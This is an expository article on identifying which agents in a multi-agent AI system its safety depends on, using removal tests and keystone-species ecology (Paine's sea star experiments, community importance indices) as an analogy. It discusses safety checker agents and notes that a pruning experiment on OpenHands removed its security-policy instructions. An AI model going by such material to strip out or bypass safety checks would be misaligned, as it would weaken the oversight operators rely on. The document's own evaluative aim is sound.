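# Finding the load-bearing agent in a multi-agent AI system when usage misleads

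## What usage counts measure and what removal measures

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models, each with its own role, that work together on one task. One agent may plan the work, others carry it out, and another may check the result before a user sees it. The people who run such a system often need to know which agents its safe behaviour depends on, so that they can protect those agents, retest them after an update and keep them when cutting costs. The easiest evidence to get is a count of how often each agent ran, but this measures only activity. To find out how much worse the system would behave without an agent, someone has to remove or alter the agent and run the system again. An agent is *load-bearing* if removing or replacing it materially changes the safety measure under study. Ecologists found the same gap between abundance and effect in keystone species, which influence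 their community much more than one would expect from their numbers.

### Agents, pipelines and their logs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Here, an agent also has its own role and instructions and works as one part of a larger system. Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows, whether through a message, a structured call or a shared file. A *pipeline* is a set of agents that pass work to one another to produce one result. An *orchestrator* is the agent that assigns work to the others and combines what they return.

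Reid and colleagues asked Australian firms what they were running in mid-2026. They found coding tools in which an orchestrator starts worker agents on parallel subtasks, and customer-service systems in which a router agent sends each query to a specialist. Deliberate coordination between agents was otherwise still rare. In a router system, a specialist may rarely run because few customers ask about its subject, but that does not affect how badly things go when it is missing.

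Developers decide what a log of these calls contains, though a common format is emerging. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for software monitoring, requires only the kind of operation and the model provider for every call to an agent. The log also includes the agent's name, identifier and version when available, and an error type if the call failed. The recommended fields include the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote. Recording the messages themselves is optional.

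Anyone can use such a record to compute *invocation frequency*, the number of calls to an agent or its share of all calls. Without the message text, an analyst can see that a checking agent ran and finished normally, but not whether it passed or rejected the draft. Reid and colleagues recommend fuller logs, with handoffs, intermediate outputs and context, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. These logs help a good deal with explaining what happened, but even a complete log covers only the run that took place, and an agent's contribution depends on what would have happened without it.

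### Putting a number on safety

Comparing a system with and without one of its agents requires a numerical measure of safe behaviour. The most direct is the number of unsafe outputs released, meaning answers that reach the user and break a stated rule. For deliberate attacks, the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result, so 5 successes in 100 attempts is a rate of 5%. Refusals are another measure, but correct refusals, such as declining to help with a poisoning, need to be counted separately from mistaken ones, such as declining to answer a question about aspirin doses.

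All of these measures depend on a person or another model judging which outputs are harmful, so errors in that judgement carry over into the measures. They can also give different results for the same agent. An agent that filters hostile instructions out of web pages may greatly lower the attack success rate without affecting refusals. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining an agent's importance only relative to a scoring function, which turns the record of a run into one number.

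### An invented example

In this invented example, a company answers customers' questions with four agents. The planner, which acts as orchestrator, splits each request into three parts. The writer drafts each part, and the formatter puts the draft into the house layout. A fixed rule sends drafts on hazardous subjects to the checker, which rewrites anything unsafe. Of 1,000 requests, 20 trigger the rule, and the checker runs once on each.

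Staff then rerun the same 1,000 requests with one agent missing. Drafts go straight to the formatter if the checker is missing, and answers go out as plain text if the formatter is. They never remove the planner, because nothing else starts without it.

| Agent | Calls | Share of all calls | Unsafe answers when it is missing | Answers delivered when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1,000 | 19.9% | not tested | not tested |
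| Writer | 3,000 | 59.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Formatter | 1,000 | 19.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Checker | 20 | 0.4% | 13 | 1,000 |

The intact system delivers 1,000 answers, 1 of which is unsafe. Removing the checker, which comes last in any usage ranking, adds 12 more unsafe answers.

An agent's impact is its trigger rate multiplied by its average effect when triggered. The checker is triggered on 20 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 0.02, and prevents 12 unsafe answers on those 20, an average effect of 0.6. Its impact is therefore 0.012 unsafe answers prevented per request, or 12 per 1,000. The formatter has a trigger rate of 1 but no effect on safety, so its impact is 0. The trigger rate is the share of requests that trigger an agent at least once, so the writer's rate is 1 even though it runs three times per request.

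The formula assumes that removing the agent changes nothing in requests that never reach it. That is usually reasonable, but it fails if the agent's presence affects other runs. For instance, the planner's instructions might mention the checker, leading the planner to take more risks, or the checker might leave notes in a memory that other agents read. The formula then needs a second term for the untriggered requests, and there are so many of them that even a small effect on each can matter. A change of half a percentage point in the rate of unsafe answers across the other 980 requests would come to about 5 unsafe answers, nearly half the checker's direct contribution.

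Usage counts measure the first factor of the product but not the second. Either factor can change without the other. If hazardous requests doubled to 40 and the checker remained as effective, it would prevent 24 unsafe answers, though the agent itself had not changed. If the staff had tested only requests without hazardous subjects, the removal test would have measured the checker's impact as zero. The result of a removal test therefore depends on which requests it includes, and testing an agent that is rarely triggered requires many of them.

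The busiest part of a system may therefore matter little for its safety. The formatter runs 50 times as often as the checker but prevents nothing. The writer accounts for three in five calls, and it produces the unsafe text. Low usage doesn't indicate importance either. An agent that ran 20 times to add a seasonal greeting would have the same usage figures as the checker but no effect on safety. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) describes a sparingly used checking agent in a real system, AWorld. This agent, called Guard, runs at key steps and mainly verifies facts. How much a particular agent of this kind contributes still has to be measured.

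Without the writer, the system has the best safety figure in the table, zero unsafe answers, because it releases no answers at all. Ranking the versions by unsafe outputs alone would therefore suggest that removing the writer makes the system safer. Dividing by the number of answers does not fix this, since 0 out of 0 is undefined, and a half-broken system that handled only the easiest requests would have an excellent ratio. The remedy is to measure both usefulness and safety on the same runs, and to treat a safety gain as real only if the system still does its work.

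Token counts can mislead in the same way, and have misled in practice. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods that make multi-agent systems cheaper to run by deleting agents or the links between them. On a set of programming problems, one method cut the tokens in the agents' prompts by about 98%, from 11,590 per problem to roughly 200. It removed 11 of the 12 possible agent activations in a system of six agents and two rounds. Accuracy fell by 17 points, from 87% to under 70%, a loss that the token count alone would not have shown.

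### Four terms for scoring an agent

*Ablation* means running the system with one part removed and comparing the result with the intact system. Removing the checker raises the number of unsafe answers from 1 to 13. The result of an ablation depends on what, if anything, the experimenter puts in the removed part's place. *PublicAgent* (2025), a study of a system that answers questions from open government data, removed one specialist at a time and let the orchestrator cover for it. Across five models, the version without its analysis agent lost between 76% and 100% of comparisons with the full system. Those figures measure what the specialist adds beyond the orchestrator's best attempt at the same job, which is a more demanding test than leaving the job undone. Removing the orchestrator may leave a system that can't run. Lu and colleagues note that a common workaround scores such broken versions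 zero, which mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

*Replacement* keeps an agent's role and connections but changes the model that fills it. If a cheaper model takes over as checker and the system releases 5 unsafe answers instead of 1, the effect of the replacement is 5 − 1 = 4 more unsafe answers. This result depends as much on the substitute as on the original. Unlike ablation, replacement tests whether the role needs this particular model, so it is the right test for an operator who plans to downgrade an agent but keep its role.

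*Leave-one-out* scores each agent by the change seen when it alone is removed or altered. In the invented system, the scores are 13 − 1 = 12 for the checker, 1 − 1 = 0 for the formatter and 0 − 1 = −1 for the writer. The writer's score is negative because removing the writer breaks the pipeline, not because the system becomes safer.

A part's *Shapley value*, a measure from cooperative game theory, is its marginal effect averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose the planner and writer stay in place and the system with neither checker nor formatter also releases 13 unsafe answers. Adding the checker prevents 12 of them whether it comes before or after the formatter, so its value is (12 + 12) / 2 = 12. This matches the leave-one-out result, but the two measures differ when agents can substitute for one another. Calculating Shapley values requires a result for every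 combination of agents. Scoring four agents requires 16 versions of the system, compared with 5 for leave-one-out (the intact system and one removal each), and scoring ten requires 1,024, compared with 11.

### Cutting agents to save money

These distinctions matter more because researchers remove agents to reduce computation as well as to study them, and the literature on doing so is growing. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that pruning a fifth of the agents and a quarter of the links reduced token use by 25%, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 89.6% to 90.7%. Pruning 40% of the agents reduced token use further but lowered accuracy to 88.7%, largely because of losses on a programming test.

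It is doubtful how well such methods identify the agents that matter. Zhang and colleagues compared each of their five methods with random pruning on the same budget. The methods lowered accuracy by 0.77 points on average, while random pruning lowered it by 0.44. One extreme failure worsens the methods' average, but they also beat random pruning in only 12 of 25 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The tests used small models, and larger ones might behave differently.

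Removing a seldom-used agent eliminates few calls. Cutting the invented checker, for example, would eliminate only 20 of 5,020. Removal can save more by shortening the remaining calls, which may carry descriptions of parts they don't use. *SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a run in which OpenHands, an open-source agent system, counted books in a library inventory. Every call to the model carried descriptions of 64 available skills. Removing those descriptions, along with a file editor and some guidance on version control, cut token use by 32% without changing the steps or the answer. Adding an agent can also reduce token use. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, adding a supervising agent reduced it by nearly 30% on average on GAIA, a test of general question answering, while task success remained competitive.

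An experiment on OpenHands also shows how measures of economy can leave out safety. Gao and colleagues switched off each of its 27 modules in turn on 50 GAIA questions and recorded task success and token use. They kept the three modules whose removal had clearly lowered the score, then removed the rest in batches, starting with those whose removal looked most favourable for token use. With 24 modules gone, success on a separate set of 60 questions had risen from 29.4% to 35.0%, and token use had fallen by more than a quarter. The removed modules included the security policy and, in the second batch, the instructions to assess the security risk of an action. These modules are blocks of instructions, not agents, and the experiment did not measure safety, so it gives no evidence that OpenHands became less safe. But a selection rule based only on task success and token use counts the tokens used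 by a part meant to prevent harm and leaves out the harm it prevents.

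## Paine's sea star removals and their re-examination

In June 1963 Robert Paine, a zoologist who had recently joined the University of Washington, began prying sea stars off a short stretch of the state's Pacific coast and throwing them into deeper water to see what would happen to the rest of the shore without them. Ecologists have argued over the result for more than fifty years, and much of the argument applies to any test that removes one part of a system, such as an agent from a multi-agent AI system.

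### The removal at Mukkaw Bay

The rocks of Mukkaw Bay, near the north-western tip of Washington, are under water at high tide and exposed at low tide. The animals and algae on them compete mostly for space, and the California mussel can crowd out nearly all the others. Its main predator is the ochre sea star, *Pisaster ochraceus*, which also eats barnacles, limpets and chitons (flat, armoured molluscs that graze on algae). Where the sea star is present, adult mussels form a band across the middle of the shore and rarely dominate the rock below that band.

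In *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, Paine (1966) described keeping *Pisaster* out of a plot about 8 metres long and 2 metres from top to bottom. He left an adjacent stretch alone as a control. At irregular intervals he ran lines across both areas and recorded the number and density of the larger invertebrates and algae.

In the plot cleared of sea stars, a small acorn barnacle settled first, and by September it covered 60 to 80% of the available space. By the following June, fast-growing young mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding it out. The algae were losing places to attach, except for one species that grows on other organisms. The chitons and larger limpets moved away because they lacked space and food. The control plot looked the same throughout.

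Paine reported a fall from 15 species to 8. The species he named on the undisturbed shore add up to 15: the mussel, three barnacles, an anemone, two chitons, two limpets, four algae, a sponge, and a sea slug that feeds on the sponge. He left the sea star out of the count, and he had no data on the smaller animals living among the algae and mussels.

Several of the species that declined after the removal had no direct link to the sea star. *Pisaster* doesn't eat the sponge, the slug or the anemone, yet the sponge and slug were displaced from the plot and the anemones thinned out. Paine's detailed record of what *Pisaster* ate, which covered 1,049 food items, would not have pointed to these three species. They depended on *Pisaster* because it kept rock open by eating other species. A log of which agents exchange messages would also not show this kind of dependence, since an agent can benefit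 from another without receiving anything from it.

The plot also had a second predator, a small snail that drills into barnacles and mussels. Its density rose 10- to 20-fold after Paine removed the sea stars. This probably slowed the mussels' spread, but it had no apparent effect on the number of species. Paine attributed the lack of effect to how the two predators feed. A snail drills one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock, while a sea star can remove 20 to 60 barnacles at once and leave bare rock. An observer who measured only the remaining predators' activity would have seen a large increase and might have concluded that the snails had taken over the sea stars' role.

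The experiment had one cleared plot and one control, so it gives no estimate of how much two neighbouring stretches of shore might diverge without intervention. An unusually heavy settlement of mussel larvae on one plot could have caused some of the difference. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the change was large, the control barely changed, and Paine could watch each step by which one species displaced another. We can reasonably conclude that removing *Pisaster* transformed this plot, but not how large the effect would be on an average shore or how often there would be no effect.

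Paine also compared Mukkaw Bay with two distant shores. He found 45 species in a Gulf of California food web whose top predator was another sea star, and 8 in one in Costa Rica, where there was no comparable predator. The pattern fits his hypothesis, but the shores differ in climate and many other ways, and he spent only five days observing in Costa Rica. His removal experiment is stronger evidence because the two stretches of shore it compared were side by side.

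### Longer removals and the grazers of Tatoosh Island

Paine kept the Mukkaw Bay plot clear of sea stars for about five years and started a second removal on Tatoosh, a small island off the same coast. His *Intertidal community structure* (1974) reports both. The mussels advanced 0.85 metres down the shore in five years at Mukkaw Bay and up to 1.93 metres in three years on Tatoosh. Mukkaw Bay now had two control sites, and the mussels did not move at the control sites in either place. Getting the same result at a second site supported the causal claim more strongly than further measurements of the first plot could have.

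The reported effect also grew over the longer period. In 1966 Paine reported a net loss of seven species at Mukkaw Bay, and by 1974 he reported that mussels had excluded more than 25 from the rock. His first list contained only 15 species, so part of the increase must come from a fuller list, but part may come from the extra time. The goose-necked barnacle was among the species that benefited early from the removal, and Paine's survival data for it suggested that mussels can take up to 76 months to exclude a competitor. Anyone running a one-year experiment would have counted such a species as a survivor.

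The two sites responded differently when the sea stars came back. *Robert T. Paine* (Power, Estes and colleagues, 2018), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reports that mussels still dominated the Mukkaw Bay plot after Paine stopped removing sea stars from it, because the mussels had grown too large for the sea stars to eat. On Tatoosh, he removed sea stars for 25 years and let them return in 1995. By 2013 the sea stars had recovered and the mussels were losing ground, according to Scientific American's *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology*. Restoring a missing part may therefore reverse the damage slowly or not at all, and measuring the harm done by its removal does not show which will happen.

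Paine also ran an experiment on Tatoosh that was closer to the problem of ranking agents. He tested seven grazing animals (six molluscs and a sea urchin) for their effect on young kelp, rather than starting from a predator already suspected of being important. University of Washington Magazine's *Tiny island off Washington coast is a land of discovery* describes the wire cages bolted to the rock and the rings of epoxy coated with antifouling paint, which let waves through but kept chosen animals in or out.

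He compared the amount of kelp with and without a grazer and divided the proportional change by the number of animals in the enclosure. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, a paper that Paine co-wrote, give the formula:

effect per animal = (kelp with grazers − kelp without grazers) / kelp without grazers × 1 / number of grazers

As an invented example, suppose an enclosure without grazers holds 200 young kelp and an enclosure with five urchins holds 50. The proportional change is (50 − 200) / 200 = −0.75, so the effect per urchin is −0.75 / 5 = −0.15. A grazer species that doesn't change the number of kelp scores zero, however abundant it is.

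Two of the seven, the urchin and a chiton, could wipe out the algae when they were numerous. The other five had effects close to zero. Power and colleagues cite two further field studies, one of a praying mantis in an old field and one of predators on mudflats and mussel beds, that also found many weak effects and a few strong ones. This pattern is encouraging for anyone looking for a few species to protect, but it gives no reason to expect the same among AI agents, whose roles a designer has chosen.

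The seven-grazer study had limits. Paine ran it for eight months on a simplified stand made up almost entirely of one competitively superior kelp, which reduced noise but removed most of the community. Because the score is per animal, a rare species with a high score may still have little total influence. Keystone indices treat abundance differently. Testing grazers separately also cannot show how they act together. Testing every combination, as Shapley values require, would take 128 treatments for seven species, and Power and colleagues call the number needed for a whole community prohibitive in most cases.

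### Which species are counted

The most serious challenge to the 1966 result came from Lafferty and Suchanek (2016). In *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, they accepted that mussels took over the rock but disputed that diversity fell, because a mussel bed is itself a habitat. Algae and barnacles grow on the shells, crabs and worms move through the gaps between them, and other animals live in the silt underneath. Mussels displaced seven of the species that had held space on the rock, but mussel beds in the same region house more than 300 species.

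| What is counted | Sea stars present | Sea stars absent or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Species occupying the rock itself | about 15–18 | about 8 |
| All species, including those living on and among others | about 45 | more than 300 |

The first row supports the usual summary of Paine's work, that predators maintain diversity, and the second supports the opposite. Both can be correct because "diversity" covers a different set of species in each.

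Suchanek obtained the figure of 300 from 54 samples of mussel bed, 5.4 square metres in all, which he collected between 1974 and 1976 at three sites on Tatoosh and one at Shi Shi, elsewhere in Washington. He found 304 species and more than 389,000 organisms. None of the samples came from Paine's plot, and 39 of the 54 came from the high or middle shore. Mussels form a band on the middle shore even where sea stars are common, so many of these species presumably lived, uncounted, near Paine's control area too. Removing the sea star lets the bed and its inhabitants spread downwards. The total number of species very probably rises on a patch of rock that changes from algae to mussels, but the gain across the whole shore may be much smaller, since most of those species already lived elsewhere on it.

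Some of the displaced species were still in the area. Suchanek's samples include 521 individuals of the sponge and 19 of one of the chitons that had left Paine's plot. A count confined to bare rock can't show whether a species has died out locally or only lost its place on the rock.

Paine knew about this limitation. He acknowledged in his 1966 paper that he had no data on the small animals, and in 1974 he stated that his conclusions covered only "primary" space, meaning bare rock or rock with a crust of coralline algae. Most papers that cite the 1966 article omit this qualification. Lafferty and Suchanek found that about 1% specify that it concerned species holding primary space, 0.5% mention that mussels provide a habitat, and around 30% state generally that predators reduce competition and promote diversity. Paine later called the article "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant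 professor".

The right count depends on its purpose. Leaving out the worms in the silt makes sense when studying competition for rock, but not when deciding how much life a shore supports. Choosing a safety measure for an AI system involves the same problem, because an agent that improves one measure may worsen another. The practical lesson from the mussel beds is to record what the measure excludes before the removal, since the excluded part may change in the opposite direction and by a larger amount.

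### A smaller sea star and the turban snails

*Pisaster* gained a reputation for controlling prey besides mussels. One was the black turban snail, a common grazer whose smaller individuals tend to live higher on the shore. Simons (2016), in *Shrinking the Keystone*, recounts that soon after Paine introduced the keystone idea, he attributed the snails' size and distribution to *Pisaster*, although they were not among *Pisaster*'s two favourite foods. The snails' pools often also contained *Leptasterias*, a nocturnal sea star 1 to 5 centimetres across that hides in cracks and eats small and medium-sized turban snails.

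*Shifts in intertidal zonation and refuge use by prey after mass mortalities* (Gravem and Morgan, 2017) uses three die-offs in northern California to compare the effects of two sea stars, *Leptasterias* and *Pisaster*, on snails. Gravem and Morgan surveyed snails in tidepools at Bodega Head in the spring of 2010, and nearly all the *Leptasterias* there died that November. By the next spring the snail population had grown 2.4-fold, and snails 6 to 9 millimetres across, which are especially vulnerable to *Leptasterias*, had increased by about 400%. Small snails also moved down the shore and into the pools. *Pisaster* died off in 2011 and again in 2013. By 2014 the snail population had grown a further 1.7-fold, but mainly in sizes that *Pisaster* does not favour, so Gravem and Morgan attributed most of this second rise to the continuing absence of *Leptasterias*.

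This is fairly good evidence that an overlooked species caused part of the effect credited to a famous one. However, the natural experiment had no control site, no replication and only one baseline survey. A run of good breeding years could also have raised snail numbers, though both later surveys found a steady supply of young snails, so a single good year is unlikely to explain the increase. *Trait-mediated indirect effects in a natural tidepool system* (Gravem and Morgan, 2019) adds experimental support. Snails that the researchers added to pools containing *Leptasterias* fled within days, and snails used the pools more for one to ten months after the researchers removed the sea stars. These results show where snails go, but not how many survive.

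The evidence against *Pisaster* is weaker than the evidence for *Leptasterias*. *Pisaster* prefers large snails, and a turban snail takes around 12 years to reach that size. The last survey took place less than three years after the first *Pisaster* die-off, too soon for a surge in large snails to appear. Some *Pisaster* also survived. Large snails could have moved lower on the shore quickly and did not, but crabs, octopuses and fish may have kept them where they were. None of this work on snails bears on Paine's original finding about mussels.

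Although *Leptasterias* matters this much in some places, it showed no clear sign of replacing *Pisaster*, the larger predator, at four sites in Oregon. Sullivan-Stack and Menge (2020), in *Testing ecological release as a compensating mechanism for mass mortality*, studied these sites, where *Pisaster* density had fallen by 59 to 84% during 2014. They predicted that *Leptasterias* would become larger and more numerous and spread down the shore, because earlier work in Washington had found that the two species compete for food. Its density and distribution showed no clear change, and its body size fell. In an enclosure experiment, they found no competition between *Leptasterias* and young *Pisaster* of similar size. They attribute the difference between the regions to food supply and to how far the two species' habitats overlap.

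Another Oregon team planned four treatments, according to a description at BCO-DMO, a repository for oceanographic data: both lesser predators present, whelks removed, *Leptasterias* removed, and both removed. *Leptasterias* was so rare in the plots that the team merged the treatments and tested only the whelks. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of the sea star's effect, which is different from an estimate of zero. Tests of a seldom-used agent can run into the same problem.

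### How far a removal result extends

Power and colleagues call experimental removal the most convincing way to measure how strongly one species affects others. They also warn that it is usually unclear how far an isolated field experiment applies to other places, times or communities. Later work on *Pisaster* supports this warning. Bruce Menge, a former student of Paine's, found that the sea star tends to control mussels on exposed coasts like the one Paine studied and has less influence on sheltered ones. Its control also depends on there being enough sea stars and enough mussels. "But it's one site," Menge told Simons of Paine's work. In New England, Menge and Jane Lubchenco found the reverse. Predators hold mussels back in sheltered places there, but heavy surf keeps predators away and lets mussels dominate. Foster (1990) listed Paine's 1974 paper among the studies whose results ecologists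 had extended to the entire Northeast Pacific coast, and questioned the evidence for doing so.

In the 1966 experiment, removing *Pisaster* from one plot at Mukkaw Bay reduced the number of larger species on the rock from 15 to 8 in under three years. Later removals support the same conclusion at a second site and over a longer period. They do not establish that *Pisaster* controls every species it eats, that it matters equally on other coasts, or that no other predator could replace it under different conditions. A null result is also limited, because a species whose removal has no observed effect may still affect something nobody counted, may take longer to matter than the experiment lasted, or may have had a substitute present.

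An AI team can repeat a removal experiment much more easily than Paine could. It can run the intact system and the version without its checker on the same 1,000 requests, repeat both many times, and see how much the number of unsafe answers varies by chance. But repeating the test on a narrow set of requests won't show how the system handles other kinds, just as extra plots at Mukkaw Bay wouldn't have shown what happens on a sheltered coast. Repetition doesn't make up for a short test either. If the agents share a memory that accumulates bad advice once the checker is gone, a test that starts each request with an empty memory will miss that harm.

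## Keystone indices and the objections to them

Paine's removals showed how two stretches of shore changed without one species of sea star, but they gave ecologists no way to compare it with a beaver or a fig tree, whose numbers and effects are quite different. In 1996 a group that included Paine proposed an index for this purpose, which divides the effect of removing a species by its abundance. Anyone with a removal test and a call log can calculate the same index for an AI agent, and a seldom-called agent with any effect on safety will tend to score highly. But the score is a poor guide to which agent to protect, because it measures effect per call, not the total harm the agent prevents.

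### How the label spread

Paine introduced the term "keystone species" in 1969. According to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’*, the paleoecologist Estella Leopold had told him the idea deserved an evocative name, and he took it from the wedge-shaped stone at the top of an arch. The early meaning was fairly narrow. *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation* (Mills, Soulé and Doak, 1993) identifies two requirements in it. The predator had to prefer a particular prey and control its numbers, and that prey had to be able to drive out other species if left alone. The sea star and the California mussel meet both requirements.

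The evidence for Paine's second example is weak. He suggested that large triton snails had protected corals on the Great Barrier Reef by eating crown-of-thorns starfish, until souvenir collectors took too many of the snails. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012), in *The keystone species concept*, point out that a triton eats only about one of these starfish a week. The location of the first outbreak did not match the places tourists visited most, and there were three more outbreaks after the snails gained protection in 1969.

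Other ecologists soon dropped the two requirements. Mills and colleagues sorted the published uses into five kinds:

| Kind of keystone | Example | Expected result of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Sea otter | Sea urchins multiply and eat the kelp that shelters other species |
| Prey | Snowshoe hare in Newfoundland | Lynx decline, which helps the more vulnerable arctic hare |
| Plant | Tropical figs and palms | Fruit-eating birds and mammals lose a critical food |
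| Link | Hummingbird that pollinates several plants | The plants fail to reproduce |
| Modifier | Beaver | Dams disappear, along with the habitats they create |

The meaning of "keystone" had become so broad that ecologists could apply the label "keystone prey" to two species with opposite effects. The original theoretical account predicted that removing a keystone prey species would raise the number of other species in the community, but a later version of the same model predicted a fall.

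Mills and colleagues also looked for studies that named a keystone and described or predicted a specific change in the community after its removal. They listed four, and in each the loss was about half or more of the species or animals considered. Only two had observed the loss; the other two had predicted or hypothesised it. Mills and colleagues warned against using this pattern to define a keystone as any species whose removal eliminates half the others.

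Mills and colleagues objected mainly to basing conservation law and policy on keystone species. The term had no agreed definition, and a species might be a keystone in one setting but not in another. Removing several ordinary species together could do as much damage as removing a keystone. They also doubted that ecologists knew how unusual strong effects were. Only Paine's test of seven grazers had measured the spread of effects within a community, and two of the seven (29%) had strong effects, which is not obviously a small minority. If most species matter about equally, protecting a few supposed keystones will fail to protect the rest. Mills and colleagues recommended that ecologists drop the label and measure how strongly species interact.

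Ecologists kept the label and tried to define it. Participants at a small conference in Hilo, Hawaii, held from 8 to 11 December 1994, agreed that a keystone species has a large impact on its community or ecosystem, and one "much larger than would be expected from its abundance". This definition excludes a rare parasite, if its effect is trivial, as well as a dominant forest tree, whose effect is large because the tree is so abundant. Mills later co-wrote the 1996 paper that turned the definition into an index.

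The agreement did little to slow the term's spread. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker found that researchers in 2010 and 2011 applied it to species including the Nile crocodile, a parasitic fungus, a Japanese bamboo grass and a squid. Ishana Shukla and colleagues later surveyed 157 studies and collected 230 supposed keystones, according to Quanta Magazine. They recorded how ecologists had used the term but did not test whether each species met the definition.

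### The community importance index

Power and colleagues called their index *community importance*, or CI. It needs a *trait*, which can be any measurable property of the community, such as the number of species or the rate of plant growth. It also needs p, the abundance of the species relative to all the other species together, usually by weight of living matter (biomass). The general form is:

CI = [d(trait) / dp] × [1 / trait]

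The first bracket is the rate at which the trait changes as the species becomes slightly more or less abundant. The second converts that rate into a proportional change. Power and colleagues specify a full derivative rather than a partial one, so the index includes indirect effects that occur as the rest of the community responds. The sea star's score would therefore include the loss of the sponge at Mukkaw Bay, although the sea star never ate the sponge.

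Field ecologists can rarely measure the effect of a slight change in abundance, so they usually remove the species altogether. The formula then becomes:

CI = [(trait intact − trait after removal) / trait intact] / p

A positive score means the trait fell after the removal, and a negative score means it rose. A species whose effect matches its abundance scores 1 or −1. For example, if p is 0.1 and removing the species reduces plant growth by 10%, CI is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. If p is only 0.01, the same reduction gives a score of 10.

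The two forms agree only if the trait changes in a straight line with abundance. Suppose a predator with p = 0.02 lives among 40 other species. Halving its numbers leaves 39 of them, but removing it leaves 20. The removal form gives (20 / 40) / 0.02 = 25. Estimating the derivative from the halving gives (1 / 40) / 0.01 = 2.5. Both figures are correct, but a manager deciding whether to allow some hunting needs the smaller one, and a manager facing the predator's extinction needs the larger. The same distinction applies to calling an agent less often and deleting it.

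A keystone species needs a large total effect as well as a high score. Power and colleagues require the absolute value of CI to be much greater than 1, and the total effect, before any division by p, to be large enough to detect and to influence the system profoundly. They illustrate the second condition with two viruses, each with almost no biomass. One makes wildebeest sneeze and the other kills lions or wild dogs. Either could have an effect far out of proportion to its biomass, but only the second might change the ecosystem enough to qualify. They placed these viruses and several other species on a chart of effect against biomass, and described the positions as educated guesses.

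### The index applied to an invented pipeline

The four-agent customer-service pipeline described earlier is only an illustration of the index, with calls in place of biomass, because the pipeline is invented and the index was designed for species. The checker made 20 calls and the other agents made 5,000, so p = 20 / 5,000 = 0.004.

One possible trait is the number of *safe completions*, meaning requests that end with an answer that breaks no rule. The intact system produces 999 from 1,000 requests, and the system without its checker produces 987:

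CI = [(999 − 987) / 999] / 0.004 ≈ 3

Another possible trait is the number of unsafe releases, which rises from 1 to 13:

CI = [(1 − 13) / 1] / 0.004 = −3,000

The same 12 answers produce both scores. The scores differ a thousandfold because the formula divides by the trait's value in the intact system, which is 999 in one calculation and 1 in the other. If the intact system had released no unsafe answers, the second calculation would require division by zero. Paine's formula for his grazers divided by the value when the animals were absent. Doing the same here would change the second score from −3,000 to about −231.

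The second score is also more sensitive to chance. One extra unsafe release in the run without the checker would move it by 250, to −3,250, and one extra in the intact run would more than halve it, to −1,375. In either case, the score based on safe completions would move by only about 0.25, or 8%. A team that calculates the index at all should therefore use safe completions.

The writer and formatter can be scored in the same way. The planner has no score because the staff never removed it.

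| Agent | p | Fall in safe completions when removed | CI for safe completions | CI for unsafe releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 3,000 / 2,020 = 1.49 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Formatter | 1,000 / 4,020 = 0.25 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Checker | 20 / 5,000 = 0.004 | 1.2% | 3.0 | −3,000 |

The writer's p exceeds 1 because it makes more calls than the other three agents combined. Removing it ends every safe completion, yet it scores 0.67, less than a quarter of the checker's score. It also scores 0.67 for unsafe releases, because removing it cuts them from 1 to 0. Losing every good answer and eliminating every bad one therefore get the same score, so the choice of trait has to make clear whether the change is an improvement.

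Rearranging the checker's first calculation shows what the index measures:

CI = (12 / 20) × (5,000 / 999) ≈ 0.6 × 5 = 3

The 0.6 is the checker's average effect when triggered, and the other factor is the number of calls the other agents make for each safe completion. The trigger rate cancels out, so doubling the hazardous requests would double the harm the checker prevents but leave its score at about 3. If a developer had the writer draft each answer in six parts, the other agents would make 8,000 calls and the checker's score would rise to 4.8, with no change in what the checker does.

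The score also depends on whether use is measured in calls or tokens. A checker that reads long drafts might have a larger share of the tokens than of the calls. If it used 2% as many tokens as the other agents combined, p would be 0.02 and its score for safe completions would fall to 0.6, below the level that indicates an effect proportional to use.

### Keystone scores from food-web models

Marine ecologists can't remove every species in a sea to score each one, so they turned to computer models. Many used Ecopath, a program that represents a food web as groups of species and balances what each group produces against what predators and fisheries take from it. From such a model they can calculate the *mixed trophic impact*, the predicted direct and indirect effect of a very small increase in one group's biomass on each of the others. *A method for identifying keystone species in food web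 models* (Libralato, Christensen and Pauly, 2006) combined these impacts with biomass to rank groups by *keystoneness*.

Valls, Coll and Christensen (2015), in *Keystone species*, reported limitations in the existing indices and compared several new combinations of impact and biomass on 101 published Ecopath models. They wanted an index in which neither component dominated the other, and checked this with rank correlations. They also used a separate classification of groups by impact and biomass to confirm the keystones the index identified. The index they selected most often identified sharks and their relatives, together with toothed whales, as keystones. The tests show that the index finds groups with high modelled impact and low biomass, as its designers intended, but they can't show that removing those groups from the sea would have the predicted effect.

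The formula for group i is:

KS = log [ √(sum of m²) × biomass rank ]

Each m is the impact of group i on one other group, and the sum covers all the others. Groups are ranked from most to least abundant, starting at 1. Suppose a group has impacts of 0.3 and −0.4 on two others and none elsewhere. The sum of squares is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. If the group is the rarest of ten, its score is log (0.5 × 10), or 0.70 in base 10. If it is the most abundant, its score is log (0.5 × 1), or −0.30.

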